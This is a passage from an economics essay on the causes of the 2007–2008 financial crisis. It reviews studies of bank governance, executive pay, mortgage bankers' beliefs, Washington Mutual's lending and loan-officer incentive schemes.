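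Managers usually want less risk than shareholders do. An investor with shares in a hundred companies can tolerate the failure of one, but a manager has only one job, and many bank chief executives also had much of their wealth in their own bank's shares. Armour and Gordon explain that American corporate governance is meant to overcome this caution. Stock options give managers a share of the gains, and the business judgment rule that protected Citigroup's directors makes it hard to sue over an honest bet that fails. This helps shareholders when an ordinary company's managers are too timid, but at a heavily indebted bank it removes one of the creditors' protections.

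Until the 1930s, many American states put more of a bank's losses on its shareholders through "double liability", which could require them to pay in a second time if the bank failed. If shareholders in the example had to pay another $5 billion on failure, their expected stake with the gamble would fall from $10 billion to $7.5 billion. They would still have only $5 billion without the gamble, so even double liability would not have stopped them.

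Capital rules address this incentive directly by requiring banks to fund themselves with a minimum amount of equity. A bank with enough equity has little reason to take a losing gamble, as the version with $70 billion of debts shows. But regulators usually set the minimum according to the estimated risk of a bank's assets. According to Haldane and colleagues, UK banks increased their leverage from 1997 to 2008 while keeping their official capital ratios roughly constant, largely by choosing assets that the rules treated as low-risk. They add that two banks could in theory both reduce their required equity by turning their loans into securities and swapping them, even though the loans themselves would not change.

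### Did shareholder-friendly banks do worse?

If pursuing shareholder value led banks to gamble, the banks where shareholders had the most influence should have taken the most risk. *Corporate Governance, Regulation, and Bank Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2006) compared banks around the world by who owned them and how their governments regulated them. It found that large owners with a substantial claim on a bank's profits led it to take more risk, while capital requirements and official supervision made no detectable difference. Laeven and Levine circulated this result in September 2006, before the crisis, and published a later version in 2009, so they didn't rely on hindsight about which banks failed.

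Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, studied how 164 banks in 31 countries, each with more than $50 billion of assets, performed during the crisis. They describe the sample in *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?* Between July 2007 and December 2008, shares in banks with more shareholder-friendly boards generally did worse. The banks whose shares had performed best in 2006 also tended to lose the most, while banks with more equity and more deposits lost less.

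By the usual standards, the shareholder-friendly banks were better governed. Beltratti and Stulz suggest that either those standards are wrong, or these banks took risks that investors liked but that turned out badly. Stulz (2012) reports that, by a standard estimate, such banks were already closer to default in 2006, which favours the second explanation. He adds that there was never a theoretical reason to expect well-governed banks to take less risk.

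*Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) compared the share returns of 296 banks, brokers and insurers from January 2007 to September 2008 with their governance at the end of 2006. The firms were in 30 countries, and each had assets above $10 billion. Their average return was −29%. After adjusting for size, leverage, industry and country, returns were about 3 percentage points lower at firms where institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension plans, held 10 percentage points more of the shares. Returns were about 4 points lower where 10 percentage points more of the directors came from outside the firm's management.

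These two results have different causes. Firms with more institutional investors had a higher estimated chance of default and more volatile share prices before the crisis, as the gambling theory predicts. Firms with more outside directors had not taken detectably more risk, but they raised more equity during the crisis, when share prices were low. This made their creditors safer at the existing shareholders' expense. When Erkens and colleagues left out the 57 firms that had raised equity, the link between outside directors and poor returns shrank to about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. Outside directors may therefore have made shareholders' losses worse by doing the opposite of risk-shifting.

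The link with institutional investors is better evidence for the theory, but it's still a correlation. These investors may have pushed banks to take more risk, or they may have bought shares in banks that were already taking it. Even with the adjustments, the statistical model explained only about a fifth of the variation in returns.

These studies of the crisis also mostly measured how much shareholders lost in one crash, whereas the theory says that risk-shifting should make shareholders richer on average and creditors poorer. A good bet, a reckless bet and a cynical bet at the taxpayer's expense can all end in the same loss. The evidence makes it fairly likely that pressure from shareholders increased the risks that some banks took, but we can't tell from it whether the shareholders or managers expected other people to pay for the losses.

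### Shareholders who own the whole market

Armour and Gordon think that maximising each bank's share price harms most of its shareholders, because they also own shares in many other companies. They imagine a bank whose equity is worth $1 million. Its manager owns half, and diversified investors own the other half, along with $100 million of shares in other companies. The manager can adopt a strategy with a 90% chance of earning $333,000 and a 10% chance of wiping out the bank's equity.

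The strategy earns the bank's shareholders about $200,000 on average, or $100,000 each for the manager and the diversified investors. But if the bank's failure would also cut the value of other companies by 10%, the diversified investors have a 10% chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $1 million. Overall, they expect to lose $900,000, while the manager still expects to gain $100,000.

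A 10% fall is a lot for one bank to cause, but the diversified investors lose overall if the failure cuts the value of their other shares by more than 1%. Armour and Gordon put the combined peak value of the ten big American firms that failed or needed emergency help at about $1.2 trillion, while Haldane and colleagues cite estimates that the crisis cost between one and five times the world's annual output.

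The bank's share price would rise even though the strategy makes some investors poorer, because selling the shares would not protect them. They would still suffer if the bank failed and the market fell, and they would miss the profits if the strategy succeeded. The shares are therefore worth more to everyone once the bank adopts the strategy, so a manager who looks only at the share price will misjudge it, even without meaning to cheat anyone.

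Diversified investors own most of the shares in large banks and may want the banks to be more cautious, but they mostly invest through funds, which have little reason to press for caution. Clients judge a fund manager against other funds, and a fund that spent money on restraining a bank would help its competitors just as much as itself. The shareholders who campaign for changes usually have a large stake in one company and want its share price to go up.

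Armour and Gordon propose making directors and senior executives of the largest financial firms personally liable to the firm if their negligence contributes to big losses. Under that rule, the suit against Citigroup's directors might have survived. There are precedents for such liability. In 1880, New York's highest court held the directors of a savings bank liable for negligence, reasoning that a bank that lives on credit can be "wrecked by a breath of suspicion". Gordon (2023) later argued that if directors may accommodate a controlling shareholder, they should also be allowed to accommodate diversified shareholders. Delaware's courts have not accepted this argument, as Laster's ruling in the Meta case shows.

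The usual reply is that companies should go on maximising their value, and governments should use capital rules and other regulation to make them pay for the harm they cause. A bank's directors know about their own loans but can't easily tell how the bank's failure would affect every other company. Capital rules don't require them to work that out. If shareholders have enough equity at stake, a bank run only for their benefit will refuse gambles that lose money on average, because the shareholders would bear the losses.

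Armour and Gordon answer that banks that maximise shareholder value will also look for gaps in the rules and lobby to weaken them, so it's unsafe to rely on regulation alone. Banks did use risk estimates to reduce their required equity, which supports this argument. But banks could also lobby against a liability rule, and Chandler's worry about judging risks in hindsight would apply to any court that enforced it. Armour and Gordon say they are much surer of the problem than of their solution. Equity also absorbs losses even when directors were careful but wrong, which a new duty for directors would not do.

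## Whether pay led bankers to take risks they understood

A trader who gets a bonus after every good year and keeps it when a bad year comes may profit from a position that, on average, loses money for the bank's shareholders. A bank full of such traders would appear to pursue profit while its staff pursued their own pay.

Pay can explain a trader's decision to buy risky mortgage securities only if the trader understood the risk, or at least suspected it. A trader who thought the securities were safe would have bought them under almost any pay scheme. Economists have therefore looked for evidence of both what bankers stood to gain and what they expected to happen.

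### How much chief executives lost

If executives' selfishness caused the losses, banks whose chief executives had less at stake alongside the shareholders should have done worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested this on 98 large American banks with combined assets of $12.3 trillion at the end of 2006, including the big investment banks. They had complete data for 95 chief executives.

The paper's main measure of incentives is the amount a chief executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. For example, a chief executive with $50 million of shares would gain $500,000. The median gain, including options, was about the same. The median chief executive's shares and options were worth about eight times his or her total pay for 2006.

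Banks whose chief executives had the most at stake did worse, even after adjusting for the bank's size, valuation and 2006 share return. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount at stake, roughly the difference between standing to gain $500,000 and $2.3 million, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower from July 2007 to December 2008 and a return on equity 10.5 points lower. Stock options had no such link with poor results. Cash bonuses seemed to have one, but it disappeared after the adjustments.

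The result depends partly on how one measures incentives. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured the chief executive's stake as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars, the link was mostly not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude only that they found no sign that a chief executive with a large stake protected a bank.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz also checked whether chief executives sold or hedged their shares in time to avoid losses. More than three-quarters reported no share sales in 2007 or 2008, and the researchers found no transactions that would have hedged their holdings. Chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on shares, with a median loss of $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that these executives took risks they thought were good for shareholders, and that the crash surprised them.

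This is strong evidence that in 2007 most chief executives did not expect a crash. It's weaker evidence about what they expected in 2004 or 2005, when a collapse might have seemed possible but years away. It also doesn't rule out risk-shifting on the shareholders' behalf. A chief executive with a large stake in an indebted bank has the same reason to gamble as the other shareholders, so we might expect the executives with the most shares to take the most risk, and some of them to lose a fortune.

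### How much they had already taken out

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) objected that people who looked only at the final losses had missed years of bonuses and share sales. They added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers received, excluding salaries, from 2000 to 2008.

| $ million, in January 2009 prices | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
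|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of holdings at the start of the period | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money. The executives kept all their bonuses, because neither firm could reclaim a bonus after the profits it was based on disappeared. Both firms made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay, but these executives had served long enough that they could sell another batch each year.

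Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not see the collapse coming, and that the paper's figures can't show whether pay changed any decision. They argue only that the executives had a reason to run too high a risk of failure at some unknown date.

That is compatible with enormous losses. For example, suppose an executive owns $500 million of shares and plans to sell half of them over the next few years. A risky strategy would soon raise the share price by 20%, because investors don't see the danger, but it might later wipe out the bank. The executive makes an extra $50 million on the early sales whatever happens. The remaining shares gain $50 million if the bank survives and lose $250 million if it fails. On average, the executive comes out ahead if the chance of failure is below one in three, while a shareholder who sells nothing comes out ahead only if it's below one in six.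 If the chance is one in four, the executive should therefore take a gamble that the shareholder should want to stop.

Bhagat and Bolton, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, extended the calculation to the chief executives of 14 of the largest American financial firms. From 2000 to 2008 these executives took out $2,662 million in salary, bonuses and net share sales, and in 2008 they lost $2,013 million on their remaining shares, which left them $649 million ahead. If the count starts in 2004, they were $412 million behind, although those at the 13 firms other than Lehman were still ahead as a group. Bhagat and Bolton prefer the longer period because the market for subprime securities began to grow around 2000, but the shorter one covers the years when banks made most of the loans that ruined them.

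The two studies even reach opposite results on whether Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, gained or lost. By Bebchuk and colleagues' figures, Fuld started with holdings of $301 million and took out $523 million, a gain of $222 million. Bhagat and Bolton subtract the $796 million he lost in 2008 from the $485 million he took out, which leaves a loss of $311 million. The first calculation compares Fuld's position with 2000, and the second with the start of 2008. To understand his incentives, we need to know whether he would have expected to end up richer by running a safer bank, and neither calculation shows this.

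Bhagat and Bolton argue that if the risks had been unforeseen, executives and long-term shareholders should have lost together. But an optimistic executive who sold some shares each year just to diversify would also have finished ahead of shareholders who sold nothing. Bhagat and Bolton partly address this objection by comparing the 14 firms with 37 lenders that took no money from the government's rescue fund. From 2000 to 2008, chief executives' median net sales were 60% of their initial holdings at the 14 firms and 4% at the 37 lenders. This could mean that the big firms' executives were more worried, but those firms may also have awarded more shares, leaving their executives with more to sell.

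Risk-taking before the crisis is better evidence of whether pay affected conduct than losses during it. According to the University of Kansas' *Professor examines risk-taking incentives of bank CEOs prior to financial crisis* (2012), the economist Robert DeYoung and two colleagues found that chief executives' contracts increased risk-taking at American commercial banks of all sizes. They also found that boards of the largest banks did not adjust the contracts to restrain it. This doesn't show that shareholders objected, since boards give executives stock options partly to make them bolder.

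### Whether risk caused high pay

Bear Stearns, Lehman, Countrywide and AIG all paid their top managers unusually well for firms of their size and type. Many people concluded that the pay had made these firms reckless. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday's Heroes*, argue that it may have been the other way round, because a risky firm has to pay more to persuade managers to work there. In their model, a manager's expected pay is:

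pay = value of the best outside offer + cost of effort + (γ/2) × β² × σ²

Here γ is how much the manager dislikes risk, β is the fraction of the firm that the manager owns, and σ² is the variance of the firm's results. If two managers each own 1% of their firms, and one firm's results typically vary by $1 billion and the other's by $2 billion, the managers' own wealth varies by $10 million and $20 million. The last term grows with the square of this variation, so if the first manager wants an extra $1 million to bear the risk, an equally cautious second manager will want $4 million.

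To test this, Cheng and colleagues used data on financial firms from 1992 to 2008. They measured each firm's risk in earlier years, sometimes as far back as when it first sold shares to the public, so that recent pay could not have caused it. Firms whose shares had moved more with the stock market later paid more. After adjusting for firm size and type, pay was 0.27 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in this kind of risk. In an earlier version of *Yesterday's Heroes*, they also found that better-paying firms were more exposed to an index of subprime securities.

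They found no link between high pay and the usual signs that managers have escaped shareholders' control, such as strong defences against takeovers. Large institutional investors, who have the most influence over pay, held larger stakes in the risky, high-paying firms. *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, asks whether the bosses were just "highly paid servants, doing the bidding of the shareholders".

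If so, the fault was again in the objective, and the bonuses were a result of it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a firm that had always offered huge bonuses could have been risky for that reason since the day it listed. But the study does undermine the common argument that high pay at the failed banks shows that executives cheated their shareholders.

### What mortgage bankers did with their own homes

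None of these studies directly measures what bankers believed. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) comes closer by examining the homes that mortgage bankers bought and sold for themselves. A banker who expected house prices to crash should have been careful about buying a house, however large the bonus for selling mortgage securities.

"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" traced 400 people who worked with mortgages, drawn from the 1,760 registered for a securitisation conference in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents and managing directors, whose work included pricing and trading mortgage securities. Some worked for banks that issued the securities and others for investors that bought them.

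One comparison group was 400 analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding. They worked for similar firms and had also done well in the boom, which helps separate the effect of beliefs from that of having a big bonus to spend. The other was 400 lawyers who did not practise property law, chosen to match the bankers' ages and locations.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Year | Mortgage bankers | Analysts | Lawyers |
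|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a dearer one | 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| | 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| | 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| | 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| | 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The bankers bought more than either group in all three years and sold less than the analysts. After adjusting for age and for already owning several homes, the bankers made about 7 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts in 2005. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the others could be. The gap between bankers and analysts was also larger in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much further than in New York.

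The 2013 version of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* compares how well people did from buying and selling their own homes. On average, each group would have done better by keeping the homes they had in 2000, but by 2010 trading had cost the bankers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. Bankers who worked for issuers did about 6 points worse than those who worked for investors. If issuers' staff had known that the securities they were selling would fail, we would expect them to have done better.

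The bankers may have bought houses simply because they had more money. Their average income, as stated on mortgage applications, rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. But bankers who expected a crash should also have expected their bonuses to stop, and so bought cheaper houses relative to their income. Instead, their average purchase rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times income. They borrowed about the usual 80% of the price, so they weren't leaving an unusual share of the risk to their lenders.

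These results make it hard to believe that mortgage bankers in general saw the crash coming, though they may have foreseen parts of it. A banker could have expected subprime borrowers to default in large numbers without worrying about the value of a house in an expensive suburb. Cheng and colleagues also couldn't see whether anyone had bet against housing in other ways, for instance by selling homebuilders' shares short. People who paid to attend a securitisation conference in 2006 may also have been more enthusiastic about the business than colleagues who had already left it.

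An average can also hide a minority who knew better. Lawsuits have uncovered emails in which CDO staff called their own products garbage, and a Deutsche Bank trader's 2005 parody of the song "Ice Ice Baby" had a line about the housing bubble looming. By contrast, Joseph Cassano of AIG told investors in August 2007 that he couldn't see how the firm would lose even one dollar on its CDO contracts. But Cassano had a reason to reassure investors, and jokes like the trader's aren't forecasts, so both kinds of remark are less informative than the house purchases of 400 people.

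Pay may also have affected what people believed. Someone who earns a bonus for every deal has little reason to look for evidence that the deals are bad, and may sincerely come to believe they're good. In that case the home purchases would reflect a real mistake, but a different pay scheme might have prevented it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say their tests can't show where the bankers' beliefs came from.

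### A forecast of the losses

Some bankers had worked out what falling house prices would do to subprime mortgages. In August 2005, Lehman's analysts published a forecast of losses on subprime mortgage pools under five scenarios for house prices (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012, *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*).

| House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
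| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts understood that losses would depend on house prices, and their loss estimates rise steeply as prices weaken, but they misjudged how far prices were likely to fall. In their last scenario, which they called "meltdown", prices fall 5% a year for three years, or 14% in total, and they gave it a one in twenty chance. Prices fell by over 30% in the 20 metropolitan areas that Cheng, Raina and Xiong cite.

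Anyone who accepted this forecast could reasonably have bought AAA slices. In the pool Citigroup sold in 2006, the slices below AAA made up 22% of the total, so losses of 17.1% would not have reached the AAA slices. But those losses would have wiped out about three-quarters of the middle slices, and bankers built CDOs largely out of slices like these. A bank that believed its industry's forecasts should therefore have seen some danger in super-senior CDO tranches.

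A one-in-twenty chance of a crash is also a large risk for a firm with leverage of 30, unless the firm is run for shareholders who can lose only their stake. Wrong beliefs probably explain most of why bankers thought a crash unlikely, but they don't fully explain why banks were poorly prepared for one that some of their own analysts had identified as a possibility.

### Why pay schemes struggle to recognise skill

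Even a board that wanted to reward only good judgement would have struggled to do so. Foster and Young (2010) proved in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* that it is very hard to write a contract that rewards skilled fund managers and keeps out unskilled ones, because an unskilled manager can imitate skill by taking a hidden risk of a rare, large loss.

Imagine a disaster with a 10% chance of happening each year, such as a collapse in some market. A manager with a $100 million fund sells insurance against it at the fair price of 10 cents per dollar of cover. The manager can sell about $111 million of cover, because the premiums bring the fund up to $111 million, just enough to pay every claim. Ignoring interest, the return in a year without a disaster is:

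0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 11%

In the first year, the fund has a 90% chance of growing from $100 million to $111 million and a 10% chance of losing everything in the disaster, so the strategy earns nothing on average. But the manager has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of returning 11% every year for five years, which looks exactly like the record of someone who really can beat the market by 11% a year. A manager who keeps a fifth of the profits would collect about $2.2 million after the first good year without having added any value.

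Even if the manager has to wait five years for the fees, there's still a 59% chance of collecting all of them. Foster and Young show that unskilled managers can capture a substantial part of the fees even if investors postpone payment, reclaim bonuses after losses or impose penalties. A large enough penalty would scare off the unskilled, but could also scare off skilled managers who fear bad luck. Foster and Young conclude that investors need to see a manager's positions and strategies as well as the returns.

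Super-senior tranches earned income in much the same way. The economist Raghuram Rajan calls such profits "fake alpha" (alpha is the return a manager earns through skill), as Makarov and Plantin note in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*.

A pay system can do damage even if nobody responds to it cynically. Suppose half of a bank's traders sell insurance against a housing crash because they sincerely think it can't happen, and the other half refuse. After five years without a crash, the sellers will have better records, and the bank will promote them and give them more money to invest. The bank can end up with a huge hidden risk that nobody chose and few people understand. This is a reason not to treat bad incentives and wrong beliefs as competing explanations.

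Seeing the positions might not have been enough either, because a person can spot a hidden gamble only if they can judge its risk. Citigroup's managers could have looked up how many super-senior tranches the bank held, but most of them would have thought the tranches safe.

### Pay rules since 2008

The obvious reform is to make executives keep their shares longer. Bhagat and Bolton proposed that top bankers should get most of their pay in shares and options that they can't fully cash in until two to four years after leaving. Until then, they could sell no more than $5 million to $10 million a year, and take no more than $2 million a year in cash. *Paid to Fail*, by Bebchuk and colleagues, likewise argued for stopping executives from keeping bonuses for profits that later disappeared.

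This would deal with executives who planned to sell before the crash. It would not stop gambling that benefits shareholders at the expense of creditors, and might encourage such gambling by tying executives more closely to the share price. Bhagat and Bolton therefore argue that banks should also have far more equity. Other economists have suggested tying executives' pay to the market price of insurance against the bank's default, so that their pay would fall if creditors became more worried about default. Bhagat and Bolton worry that executives would manipulate the bank's accounts to influence that price.

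American regulators have only partly reformed bankers' pay. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required them to ban bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks at financial firms. They proposed rules in 2011 and 2016, and some agencies tried again in 2024, but none were finalised, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation abandoned the latest proposal in March 2025. A separate SEC rule, in force since 2023, requires listed companies to reclaim executives' bonuses that were based on accounts the company later had to correct. It would probably have recovered little from Lehman or Bear Stearns, because their bonuses were based on profits that later losses wiped out, not on accounting errors.

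Britain imposed much stricter rules and has since relaxed some of them. From 2015, banks had to be able to reclaim senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years. The most senior managers also had to wait seven years or more for part of their bonus. In 2023 regulators scrapped a cap, inherited from the European Union, that limited bonuses to twice a banker's salary. In October 2025 they cut the wait for senior managers to four years and allowed banks to start paying the deferred part sooner. By Foster and Young's argument, a shorter wait makes it easier to profit from a hidden risk, though even the longer wait gave only partial protection.

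Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's review that April found that senior managers' bonuses had depended on short-term earnings and returns on equity, with no measure of risk. The bank had removed hedges against rising rates, and when its own models showed too much risk, it changed their assumptions. The managers had much clearer warnings than most mortgage bankers had in 2005, and their pay gave them a reason to ignore those warnings. However, the review did not establish that they would have acted differently under another bonus plan.

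## Loan targets, credit scores and ratings that stopped measuring risk

A mortgage can take years to go bad, so lenders that wanted to reward good lending within the year usually based bonuses on the number of loans made. Investors who would never meet the borrowers relied on credit scores, and buyers of CDOs relied on ratings. All three proxies became less reliable during the boom. Some people gamed them, which suggests that staff were pursuing goals of their own. Others kept trusting a measure after the conditions that made it work had gone, which is a case of mistaken belief.

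### Washington Mutual's four strategies

Regulators seized Washington Mutual, a $300 billion savings bank, in September 2008. It was the largest bank failure in American history. James Vanasek was its chief credit officer and then its chief risk officer from 1999 until he retired in December 2005. In *Statement of James G. Vanasek* (2010), he told a Senate inquiry that by 2000 the bank was "a company in search of an identity".

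The bank first moved into commercial lending because its chief executive wanted investors to pay more for each dollar of its earnings. It gave up after about three years and set out to open as many as 250 branches within 12 months in cities where it had none. When that failed, it tried to become the cheapest producer of mortgages, but had to write off the new software the plan depended on. By mid-2005 its executives wanted it to become a dominant subprime lender.

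Despite these changes, Washington Mutual may have had one fixed goal, a higher share price, and been bad at finding ways to reach it. The chief executive chose the first strategy for the sake of the share price, and Vanasek blamed later mistakes on growth targets that executives set to satisfy investors each quarter.

The case for subprime lending rested on "gain on sale", the bank's profit from selling a loan to investors. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, described a slide that the head of home loans showed the board in April 2006. In actual sales, the bank had earned 1.5% on a subprime loan and 0.19% on an ordinary fixed-rate one, or $3,000 against $380 on a $200,000 loan.

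Gain on sale leaves out whatever happens after the sale. Long Beach, the bank's subprime lender, had to buy back more than $875 million of loans in 2005 and 2006, and lost over $107 million on them. But it also put almost $30 billion of subprime loans into the financial system in 2006, and a 1.5% margin on those loans would be about $450 million. As long as investors kept buying, a bank that cared only about the current year's profit had good reason to make more of them.

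High-risk loans rose from 19% of Washington Mutual's lending in 2003 to 55% in 2006, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). The bank's top executives had already written that the state of the housing market "signifies a bubble" whose risks "will come back to haunt us". They can't have thought the strategy was safe, though they may have misjudged when prices would fall or how far.

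### Pay for volume, and fraud

Washington Mutual paid its loan officers for each loan, and paid more per loan if they met volume targets. It paid them more for risky loans than for safe ones, and extra for charging borrowers more than the bank's own rates. The bank judged its risk managers partly on how well they supported revenue growth.

Vanasek was confident that loan officers had at times coached borrowers to overstate their income or wealth to meet the bank's minimum requirements. Such coaching is a simple form of gaming. If the bank requires an income of $6,000 a month and the loan officer tells applicants to write down $6,000, the figure on the form no longer measures what they earn.

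In 2005 the bank's own reviewers found confirmed fraud in 58% of the loans they examined from one Californian office and 83% from another. Staff who evaded the rules on checking loans were responsible for virtually all of it. Each office had a loan officer who made hundreds of millions of dollars of loans a year and regularly won recognition from the bank. Senior managers discussed the findings but carried out almost none of the recommendations. Two years later, investigators found misrepresentations and suspected fraud in 62% of a sample of loans from the second office.

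The loan officers were pursuing their own pay, but the managers, who knew about the fraud and had the power to stop it, may have been pursuing the bank's profit as they measured it. Fraud may have done the bank little immediate harm if it sold the loan quickly. When reviewers tested 25 suspicious loans in 2008, they found that the bank had sold 11 of them after its own investigators had confirmed the fraud.

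### Small steps that nobody tested

Not all of the damage came from fraud. Vanasek said that the bank relaxed its lending rules a little at a time, and that people defended each change as necessary to keep up with competitors. Suppose a lender stops verifying income, then stops asking for a deposit, then judges borrowers by a low introductory payment. If each change raises the chance of default by half, a loan's chance of default rises from 4% to 13.5%, more than triple, although nobody proposed an increase that large.

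While house prices were rising, recent losses gave no warning of later ones, even if nobody manipulated the figures. From 1999 to 2003 the bank lost well under 0.1% a year on its mortgages. Vanasek wanted large reserves against a downturn, but accounting rules tied reserves to recent losses, and the outside auditor made him cut a $1.8 billion reserve by $500 million. The SEC and the accounting profession favoured this approach because they thought it made banks' earnings more transparent.

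The bank's best-known product, the Option ARM, was an adjustable-rate mortgage. Borrowers could choose a monthly payment too small to cover the interest, which made their debt grow. After five years, or sooner if the debt reached a set ceiling, the payment often doubled. The bank approved borrowers who could afford the low payment, and its loan officers expected most of them to sell or refinance before the increase. The bank made $30 billion of these loans in 2003 and more than $67 billion in 2004. The managers themselves had adopted a poor proxy, the ability to afford the low payment, and loan officers didn't need to cheat to meet it.

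Vanasek tried to cap the share of high-risk loans, limit loans that relied on unverified income, and suspend lending on homes the owner would not live in. He doubted these limits had much effect without firm support from top executives. Loan officers constantly threatened to leave for Countrywide or another lender if the bank rejected the loans they submitted.

At a meeting of thousands of managers in 2004, he answered the bank's advertising slogan, "The Power of Yes", by calling for "The Wisdom of No". He also urged the chief executive to take out a full-page newspaper advertisement rejecting practices such as lending subprime borrowers the full price of a house. He never got a reply to this proposal, which he admitted would lose the bank market share and some of its loan officers.

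Vanasek had reason to emphasise his own resistance, since he was in charge of risk while much of the loosening took place. But the internal fraud reviews support his description of the sales staff. He also recalled that people in the industry endlessly repeated that house prices had never fallen nationwide, and that many of them honestly but mistakenly believed it. Someone who believes this may break a lending rule for a bonus and still not expect the loan to do any harm.

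### What happened when a bank changed its loan officers' pay

Washington Mutual changed its products, customers and lending rules while house prices were rising, so we can't tell from its history how much of the damage was due to pay. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a case where the effect of pay is easier to isolate, at one of the largest American commercial banks, which wanted its loan officers to find new small-business customers.

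In 2005 the bank changed the pay of about half of its loan officers in New England. It cut their fixed salary by 20% and added a bonus based on the dollars they lent (50%), the number of loans (25%) and the speed of their decisions (25%). An officer lost the bonus if reviewers judged more than 5% of his or her approvals unsatisfactory. The bank had inherited two personnel systems from a merger and changed pay in only one of them. Officers weren't assigned to the two groups at random, but the groups' applications and decisions had shown no significant differences the year before.

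The officers with bonuses approved 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. Neither the number nor the quality of applications rose. These officers lent more than the customer had requested in 17.4% of cases, compared with about 3.5% among officers on a salary. The share of loans at least 90 days overdue within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points, from 4.3%. These figures imply that officers with bonuses would make 131 loans and see about seven defaults for every 100 loans and roughly four defaults among officers on a salary.

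The new loans looked no worse on paper, and borrowers' credit scores hardly changed. But loan officers on bonuses gave those scores nearly twice as much weight and almost ignored their own ratings of borrowers' risk. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that the officers were overlooking bad signs from interviews and other sources outside the standard data. A statistical model fitted to the previous year's loans also stopped predicting defaults among the new loans as a whole. It still worked for loans of normal size but failed for unusually large ones.

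The bank lent to small businesses rather than home buyers and kept all of the loans, so securitisation cannot explain the results. Its risk managers reported the extra defaults at the start of 2006, and the bank put everyone back on a fixed salary. It could learn quickly because the defaults appeared within months and it bore the losses itself. At Washington Mutual, rising house prices postponed the defaults and investors bore many of the losses.

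### Why weak incentives can be best

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) set out the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employee divides his or her effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose that a loan officer finds an hour of selling and an hour of checking equally tiring. The officer will do both only if:

extra pay from an hour of selling = extra pay from an hour of checking

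On a flat salary, the officer earns nothing extra for an additional hour of either task. The officer therefore gains nothing by neglecting one of them and may do as the bank asks, perhaps selling for three hours and checking for five. If the bank adds a commission worth $30 an hour for selling and can't measure checking, the officer earns most by selling all day, and a larger commission would only strengthen that incentive. The bank may therefore do best to pay no commission, if checking is important and people will do a reasonable day's work for a salary. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating the jobs, so that one person has strong incentives for the measurable work and another does the rest on a salary.

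The New England officers earned the bonus in an even easier way, by lending more to people who were already applying. This increased the measure without producing the new business it was supposed to represent. The officers brought in no extra applications, so they don't seem to have neglected checking applicants in order to find new ones.

Strong incentives may be safe if the employer can measure quality as well as volume. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, tested this with 206 loan officers from Indian banks. The officers judged real small-business loan applications that a lender had already processed, so the researchers knew which loans had defaulted. The officers never met the applicants, so they did no selling. In the basic scheme, they earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for rejecting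 an application.

When officers were instead paid for every approval, whatever happened to the loan, their approval rate rose from 71% to about 79%. Profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the size of a typical loan. A third scheme gave larger rewards for good loans and deducted money for bad ones. Under that scheme, officers' approval rate for bad loans fell by 11 percentage points, their overall approval rate fell only slightly, and profit per loan rose by about $150 to $175.

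A mortgage lender would struggle to copy the third scheme because it takes so long to find out whether a mortgage is good. When Cole and colleagues delayed the payments by three months, officers put less effort into examining applications. Many subprime loans took much longer than that to fail.

Two other results bear on whether a bank's staff behave like optimisers. An officer who cared only about pay would have approved every application under the volume scheme, but most still rejected some, perhaps to protect their professional reputations. Officers on the volume scheme also rated the same applicants 0.16 standard deviations safer, even though these ratings did not affect their pay.

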